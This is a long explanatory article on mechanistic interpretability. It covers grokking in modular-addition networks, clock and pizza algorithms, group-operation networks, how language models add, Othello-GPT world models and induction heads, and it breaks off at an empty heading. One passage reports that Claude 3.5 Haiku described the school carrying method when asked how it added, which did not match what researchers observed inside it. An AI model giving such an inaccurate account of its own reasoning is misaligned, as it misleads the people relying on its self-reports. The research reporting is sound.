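Nearly everything in the network was periodic, which was the first clue to how it worked. A sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, ten waves in total, reproduced the map from neurons to scores with an error below 0.55% of the map's size. A simple formula in a single frequency captured most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons.

Nanda and colleagues used ablation to get causal evidence. They split the network's scores into waves of different frequencies and deleted some of them. Deleting any one of the five main frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the main five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been noise. They also removed from the neurons' activations only the ten directions that the algorithm uses. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would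 get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

### What happens during the delay

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for the algorithm in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five main frequencies in the network's scores, so it shows how well the general algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and is measured on the training sums, so it shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

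| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During the long middle phase, the network gradually builds the addition circuit and relies less on memory to answer the training sums. Test accuracy barely changes in this phase, and jumps only when the network discards the memorised solution, which had been adding noise to its answers on new sums.

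Weight decay probably drives this shift from memorising to generalising. Both solutions fit the training data, but the general one needs smaller weights. Varma and colleagues used this idea to make predictions, which Barez and colleagues describe as confirmed. Memorising needs larger weights with every extra example and the general circuit doesn't, so there should be a dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than the general circuit. A network that has already grokked should then lose its general solution if training continues on a dataset below that size. This does happen and is known as ungrokking.

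Weight decay can't fully explain every case of grokking, since the division run grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They traced it to the overall size of a network's weights. The delay therefore depends a lot on settings the experimenter chooses.

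Later work disagrees about how early the algorithm appears. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied MLPs trained partly on wrong answers, including some that got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers read the position of each neuron's wave from the weights and built an idealised network with the same positions, which got 95.8% right. They concluded that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. But the researchers supplied the idealised network's clean waves, so it isn't clear how much of its accuracy comes from the original. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes weight decay pruning unneeded frequencies from a rough version of the solution.

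Researchers can't use the progress measures to forecast this behavior, because they need the finished network to know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues said they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. It is also unclear why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that an algorithm's ability to solve the task doesn't explain why training finds it, and that earlier theories had assumed the wave structure they were meant to explain.

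### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sums modulo 59. Some networks used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong's team called the clock. Others placed the numbers on circles in the same way but averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The team called this method the pizza because it uses the inside of the circle and divides it into slices.

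In the modulus 7 example, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 462.9 degrees, which is equivalent to 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. Neurons can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, so the pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply its inputs.

The disadvantage is that the midpoint of two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle is close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The score for each answer becomes

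$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

where *p* is the modulus. Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2 modulo 7, and with one frequency the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. A pizza network needs several circles partly so that one can cover for another's weak pairs.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to test a network whose attention heads they had forced to treat every position alike, which left all the computation to the later layers. When they isolated the network's circles one at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. One circle alone got 32.8% of sums right, and three got 91.4%.

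Across many transformers trained with attention at different strengths between fixed and normal, those with weak attention generally learned the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp border between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks may have used both algorithms, each on different circles.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Since many of these networks had weakened attention, the percentages don't measure how common circles are in ordinary transformers. Still, someone who reverse-engineers one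 network can't assume that the next works the same way.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows down the answer. In the modulus 113 network, *k* = 14 gives high scores to the right answer and to numbers 8 or 16 away from it, and the other frequencies rule out those wrong answers.

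Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and MLPs across a wide range of moduli. The theory assumes that each neuron follows a single wave, which their experiments largely support. So clocks and pizzas may have more in common than their names suggest. The distinction still matters for editing a network, because a pizza lacks the multiplication step that an intervention on a clock could target.

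### One network, three explanations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether the same algorithm appears in related tasks. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining any two. Another group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. The order matters here, unlike in addition.

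Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group by matrices, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, and the clock algorithm multiplies them. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks multiply such matrices for any group. The embeddings store matrices for *a* and *b*, the neurons multiply them, and the output layer multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. The sum of the final product's diagonal entries is largest for the correct answer.

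They found signs of this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups. But the random starting point affected which sets of matrices a network learned, how many it learned, and in what order. They concluded that universality holds in a weak form, in which networks learn solutions from a common family but the particular solutions are partly arbitrary.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the permutation experiments but reached a different conclusion. Except in one very simple case, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. Each neuron seemed to check whether the result belonged to a set called a coset, such as the set of all rearrangements that put object 1 in fifth place. If the result is in the set, the contributions from the two inputs cancel to zero. Enough of these checks together identify the exact rearrangement.

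If the coset account is right, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because a ReLU discards negative values and a single neuron therefore misses half the cases where its inputs fail to cancel. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Stander and colleagues made the change to 128 trained networks without retraining them, and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth.

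Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts in this dispute described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons combined to produce the answer. They proposed a third account that includes both sets of observations, and tested it by trying to turn it into a proof of the network's accuracy. If you understand a network, you should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation than running it on every input.

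Wu and colleagues' account gave a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, in about a third of the time exhaustive checking took. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out not to work as the account proposed. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because translating the explanation into a proof may make the guarantee too pessimistic.

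They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account couldn't explain, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. An explanation can evidently pass a set of causal tests and still be wrong. The researchers had every input, all the weights and a well-developed mathematical theory, none of which is generally available for a language model's behaviour. Nanda, who co-authored the two earliest studies in this line of work, later advised newcomers against such projects.

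### How language models add

Parts of ordinary addition are modular. For example, the last digit of 36 + 59 is 6 + 9 modulo 10, which is 5. A language model could therefore use circles to represent the digits, provided it also tracked the size of the numbers.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with six to eight billion parameters. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They represented each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark called this a generalised helix.

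They used activation patching to check whether GPT-J relied on the helix. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the helix version of the correct number. The nine-number helix raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's full original activation. A standard nine-number summary of the activations raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. Deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation.

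The later steps in GPT-J also resemble the toy algorithm. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the helices for *a* and *b* to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs use it to raise the right answer's score. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm.

The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the clock. A pizza network also produces a point at the angle of *a* + *b*, though the point is closer to the centre for some pairs, so finding an *a* + *b* helix doesn't show whether the model multiplied coordinates to produce it. The circles in the language models have periods that fit the decimal system, whereas the toy network's frequencies varied with its random starting point. The helix also did worse than the standard summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5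 and a simple equation, so models may represent numbers in other ways too.

Nikankin and colleagues had examined largely the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes the heuristics as simple rules carried out by scattered sets of neurons, with no general algorithm. One neuron might respond to inputs in a certain range, and another to a pattern in the last digits. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer ends up with the highest total.

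These two accounts could both be right about individual neurons. A neuron whose input depends on the helix's line could respond to a range of numbers, and one whose input depends on the circle of period 10 could respond to a last digit. The accounts differ on whether the neurons together carry out a procedure that works for any pair of numbers or a collection of rules that happens to cover the common ones.

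In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated that the answer was somewhere around the low nineties. Another recognised numbers ending in 6 and 9, and produced a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which wasn't what the researchers had seen inside it.

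As in the toy network, several partial answers overlap at the right one. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar split in a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, where slow waves gave the rough size of an answer and fast waves handled the modular part. But Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as getting the last digit from a lookup table with separate entries for pairs of digits, without trigonometry. They may have described it this way because of their method, which replaces the model's MLPs with a dictionary of separate features. A circle of period 10 could appear in such a dictionary as ten features, one for each digit.

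*Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models can converge on similar representations of numbers that function in fundamentally different ways, so similar representations don't guarantee similar algorithms. In models trained on addition from scratch, how the text was split into tokens determined whether waves appeared. When each number was a single token, as in the modular addition network, several strategies could work, and the resulting representation depended on the optimiser. The toy network gave researchers a good idea of what to look for in language models, but the waves in the two may have different causes.

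The toy task differs most from ordinary addition when the numbers get longer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* reports that models with better internal representations of numbers still failed when sums had more digits than those in training. To solve such sums, a model has to represent longer numbers and also carry digits from one column to the next. The toy network does neither, because it receives every number as one of the 113 symbols it trained on.

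## Othello-GPT and the search for internal models of a board

The modular addition network receives its whole problem in two symbols. But in a board game, the effect of a move depends on the moves before it, so a network that predicts legal moves must either track the changing position or find another way to predict them. Researchers use the term "world model" for a network's internal representation of the situation behind its data. In a board game, that situation is the arrangement of the pieces, which researchers can work out exactly from the list of moves.

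*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) tested whether transformers tracked the board by examining the moves they predicted. Li and colleagues wanted to know how a network represented the board internally. They chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

### Legal moves without a board

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Every move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares on the far side of the board.

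Othello-GPT has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its input lists the squares where the players placed discs, in order. Each square is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that C4 is next to C5, that there are two players, or that discs change colour.

The top prediction of the network trained on random legal games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate on the usual test games was still only 0.02%.

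### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was empty, black or white. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones with a single hidden layer. These are the error rates after the seventh layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
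| Trained on random games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

Even an untrained network passes on some information about which squares the players have used, so probes on it do better than guessing. The untrained network also provides a check on the nonlinear probe. If that probe had been powerful enough to work out the board from the moves by itself, it should have succeeded on the untrained network too.

The linear probe's error rate was at least 20% at every layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form. This was awkward for interpretability because many of its methods assume that features are directions.

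### Why "mine" and "theirs" work better than black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These labels suit Othello-GPT because it predicts moves for both players and the rules treat the two colours alike.

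Suppose a game begins C5, C4, D3. Black's first move turns the white disc on D5 black, and it stays black through the next two moves. The disc on E4 stays white throughout.

| Move just played | Next to move | D5 (black) | E4 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black C5 | White | Theirs | Mine |
| White C4 | Black | Mine | Theirs |
| Black D3 | White | Theirs | Mine |

A disc that isn't flipped keeps its colour, but its label switches between "mine" and "theirs" after every move. Let *s* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let *t* be 1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. A disc is black when *st* = 1 and white when *st* = −1. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, and no weighted sum of *s* and *t* matches the sign of their product in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which probably explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe succeeded.

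With the new labels, a linear probe identified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75.0% with colour labels. A nonlinear probe with colour labels reached 98.7%. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe with the new labels also works on an Othello-GPT with only one layer.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, since the researcher may have asked for it in the wrong terms. A successful probe can mislead too, because a score that sounds high may be easy to achieve from the input alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

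$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In Othello the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 100%. A simple floor is 61.8%, the share of squares that Nanda and colleagues got right by always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, the relative labels score 0.99 and the colour labels 0.35. Garg re-tested four well-known probing claims against stricter floors and found that the input text largely explained some of them. The Othello claim held, most strongly with the relative labels.

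### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board state that the probes decode. They adjusted the activations at the latest move, from the middle layers onwards, until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. If that board had *N* legal moves, they compared these with the network's top *N* predictions and counted every wrong or missing move as an error.

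Over 1,000 cases, the edited network's predictions contained 0.12 errors on average when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The network can't have learned the right predictions for those boards by memorizing similar games.

Li and colleagues' edits needed repeated optimisation through a nonlinear probe, and a technique that powerful might force the right output without following the network's normal computation. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of one probe direction to the residual stream at each layer:

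$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here *v* could be, for example, the "mine" direction for D5, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02. The success of such a simple edit is good evidence that later layers use these directions.

The linear directions also let researchers trace where the information came from. A played square never becomes empty again, so the list of moves is enough to determine which squares are occupied. Attention heads in the first layer collect that list. A linear probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% before those heads to 98.9% just after them. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

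Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Othello-GPT can't use this information to update the board one move at a time, as a human player could, because a layer can only use what lower layers computed at earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete only in the sixth layer, the early layers can't use it when processing move 21. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, the network has to compute the board in a more parallel way.

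### A board built from local rules

In 2024, a team that Nanda mentored traced parts of this method neuron by neuron. They found that when a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". It doesn't apply this rule anywhere else on the board. It also fires in some positions where the conclusion is wrong, and later layers have to correct the result.

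Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three of the later layers identified about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Still other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because edge and corner moves are rarely legal early on. The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics" consisting of such local rules, much as Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models. The team couldn't rule out a more compact algorithm operating alongside the rules.

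This finding is compatible with the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model, although the two are sometimes set against each other. The second-layer neuron changes the same "theirs" directions that the linear probe reads, and the later neurons respond to the resulting pattern of discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also describes the network as updating its internal board and then using it to choose legal moves. However, the local rules are evidence against the stronger claim that the network learned the general rule for trapping discs and applies it along any line.

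The network's size may be partly responsible. Othello-GPT is large for such a simple game, so it has room for thousands of special cases. The team suggested that a smaller network might have to learn more general rules, and so might be more like a language model, which lacks room for everything it could usefully learn. If the team is right, a testbed can be unrepresentative because it is too large for its task.

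The network can also predict legal moves without first computing the full board. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game onward, in which the network's legal-move predictions became correct in an earlier layer than its full board did. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network apparently uses both methods.

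### Testing a world model from the outside

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that legal predictions are poor evidence of a world model. Its example is a simplified Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board.

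They proposed two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same position, as it should if it tracks the board. For example, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce identical Othello boards. The distinction test takes two different positions and checks whether the network can identify continuations that are legal from one but not the other. Both tests look at longer continuations because two positions can allow the same next move and differ in their legal moves only several moves later.

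Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to both networks from Li and colleagues. They also ran a detour test, replacing some of each network's moves with random legal ones and checking whether its remaining moves were legal.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
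| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of true distinctions that the network makes. The network trained on random games, which nearly all the interpretability work uses, passed every test. People who cite this paper as evidence against Othello-GPT's world model overlook that result.

The championship network clearly failed, but the failure could be due to too little data, too little variety, or unfamiliar test positions. The network had learned from far fewer games, and those contained only moves that strong players would choose. Vafa and colleagues drew their test positions from random games, which look very different from championship games.

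Vafa and colleagues' experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan suggests that varied training data helps but doesn't guarantee a coherent world model. Transformers trained on the shortest routes between pairs of intersections made legal turns nearly 100% of the time but had a distinction recall of only 0.20. Training on random walks raised this to 1.00. But the random-walk network still failed the compression test half the time, and the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets.

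### Learning new tasks from an old board

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network uses its world model when it learns something new. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample, and looked at its answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for games that reach different boards.

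A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 for consistency on the same board and 0.62 for telling boards apart, where 1 is perfect. One trained on the new task from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other architectures, learning Othello first made the answers more consistent for the same board but also more alike for different boards.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. For example, the openings C5 and D6 leave different boards, but in both cases white's only legal replies are C4, C6 and E6. A network trained only to predict the next move does not need to tell these boards apart at this point.

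The same study trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly. When the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. They cite the local rules in Othello-GPT as support for their view that such networks rely on heuristics suited to one task.

The new-task results are evidence about what a network reuses, which can differ from what it represents. Othello-GPT's final layers contain a nearly finished list of legal moves, so further training may build on that list even if the full board is available a few layers earlier. The new-task results therefore don't contradict the editing results, but they do show that a network with an internal board won't necessarily use it for other tasks.

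*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why the network represents the whole board. After the opening C5, white's legal replies would be the same with or without the disc on C5, so representing that disc doesn't help the network predict the next move. Training can still encourage the network to represent it, because later predictions can use the information through attention, and because the network applies the same weights at every move, so a circuit that is useful at one point in the game also runs at others.

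They measured how much each of these influences contributed during training. When a square affected the next legal moves, predicting those moves helped the network learn to represent it. When a square didn't, this direct contribution was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and most of the learning came from the shared weights. The network also represented these squares less accurately. This accounts for both the surprisingly complete board and the weakness that Vafa and colleagues found.

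### Other games and larger models

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model on real chess games, one character at a time. Linear probes recovered the board from the model's activations, and editing those activations changed the board the model used. The model also estimated the players' skill, which helps predict moves in real games but would be useless in random ones. Adding a skill direction to the activations multiplied the model's win rate by up to 2.6. These results show that a model can learn a usable board from human games, although Karvonen's probes and edits are a less demanding test than compression.

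In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger system that receives the board directly. They found that the network represents the best future moves and, in some positions, needs these representations to choose its current move. A network trained on a board game can evidently learn something closer to an algorithm than a set of local rules, at least when it doesn't have to reconstruct the board first.

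Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 models with about seven billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on language often slowed the models' learning. With 20,000 random games, for example, GPT-2's error rate was 32.4% with pretraining and 26.8% without it.

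Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations had cosine similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.97 with the other model's, where 1 means identical directions. They regard this as stronger evidence for a shared representation of the board than the earlier probes. But two models that receive the same moves could have similar activations because both store the moves, so the similarity doesn't show that either one computes the colours of the discs. The edits to Othello-GPT are more convincing evidence of that computation.

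These experiments show that learning Othello doesn't depend on one small architecture, but not whether a model trained on ordinary text represents the situations that the text describes. The evidence for that comes from probes of language models for places, truth and the characteristics of users, all of which Garg re-tested with mixed results. The wording of a text often reveals the answer, which is a problem that Othello largely avoids. For example, the spelling of a place name can hint at its country, so a probe could identify the country even if the model had no internal map.

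Compression and distinction tests don't require access to a model's internals, so Vafa and colleagues could also run them on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. They used puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models. It also wrote out its reasoning before each answer, so mistakes in that reasoning could have caused some of the inconsistency.

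## One- and two-layer language models

Unlike Othello-GPT and the modular addition network, the models that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2021 processed ordinary text. They were simple enough that a person could read their weights directly. The researchers left out the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, mainly because they had made little progress in understanding them. This left an embedding, one or two layers of attention heads, and an unembedding.

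### What one layer can do

A model with no layers at all can only predict the next token from the current one. Adding one layer of attention heads lets it use earlier tokens too. Heads only add to the residual stream, so the logits at position *i* split into separate terms:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ marks which token is at position *j*, $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the embedding and unembedding, $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head *h* puts on position *j*, and $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from there. The first term is the prediction from the current token alone.

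Each head's contribution involves three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and a possible next one. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head might raise the score for "mind". Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams, and found that they explain some odd mistakes. If one head raises the scores for both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the scores for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current token affects how strongly the head attends to "keep" but not which words the head then promotes.

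In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied earlier tokens to places where those tokens were plausible. The model's algorithm is understood, but the model as a whole is still not easy to understand. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of what a single head promotes has 2.5 billion entries. They compare this to understanding a giant linear regression, where you know what every number does but can't keep them all in mind.

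### Why induction takes two layers

Suppose a model reads "violet kettle whistled near another violet" and each word is one token. The phrase "violet kettle" is unusual, so general knowledge of English won't help much, but the model could still predict "kettle" because it followed "violet" earlier.

In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the current residual stream. This is the previous-token head:

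| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | violet | nothing |
| 2 | kettle | "violet" came before |
| 3 | whistled | "kettle" came before |
| 4 | near | "whistled" came before |
| 5 | another | "near" came before |
| 6 | violet | "another" came before |

At position 6, the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token, "violet". Its keys come from the labels in the last column, so the best match is position 2. The head attends there and copies that position's token, "kettle", by raising its score as the next token. If the text then continues with "kettle", the same steps at position 7 lead to "whistled". When a token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

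One layer can't do this, because a head's attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares (and on their positions). Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position *i*. Then the scores in the two cases are

$$s_{ij}^{\text{one layer}} = e_i^\top M\, e_j \qquad\qquad s_{ij}^{\text{induction}} = e_i^\top M'\, e_{j-1}$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are matrices of learned weights. The first score compares "violet" with "kettle" and would be the same if the earlier phrase had been "copper kettle". A one-layer model can therefore copy "kettle" only if its training text made kettles likely after "violet". The second score compares "violet" with the word before "kettle", and this information reaches position 2 only because an earlier head put it there.

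Elhage and colleagues had two kinds of evidence for this account. First, the heads still attended to the right places in random sequences of tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words go together doesn't help. Second, if a head matches a token with itself and raises the score of the token it copies, the weight matrices for these two steps should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Both did in every induction head they found.

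The circuit was slightly more complicated than first reported. A software bug had distorted the diagram of which heads work together, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tested the account in similar two-layer models without MLPs by replacing the heads' attention with idealised versions. Olsson and colleagues published the results alongside their own. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss that removing the previous-token head would cause. The simple matching rule recovered about 65% for the induction head, and matching two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%.

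### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues then proposed, more broadly, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in language models of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions without changing its weights. The researchers measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th.

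"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and the larger series had six models of 4 to 40 layers. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which for the large models was only 1–2% of the way through training. The gap between the loss at position 50 and the loss at position 500 rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump.

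Events that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key from the position before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The number $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own value. The change gives a head information that would otherwise have to come from a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed strong in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Ablations in the small models showed that nearly all the in-context learning in attention-only models came from induction heads.

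Their own assessment of the evidence becomes more cautious as the models get larger:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, they had only 14 or 15 saved copies from each training run and no full set of ablations. They also noted that larger models have room for many other circuits that combine heads, which might form in the same period and account for much of the in-context learning.

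The most interesting evidence from the large models comes from individual examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-sequence test also attended to the next word to translate in parallel English, French and German text. Another handled numerically labeled lines that each followed a pattern, such as a month and then an animal. When predicting a new line's label, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern, even when the words were different. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads use the same matching procedure on more abstract features, but they couldn't trace the circuits.

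Oddly, their measure of in-context learning had about the same final value in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure excludes. Many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and large models are much better at that than tiny ones.

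### Which heads learn a task from examples?

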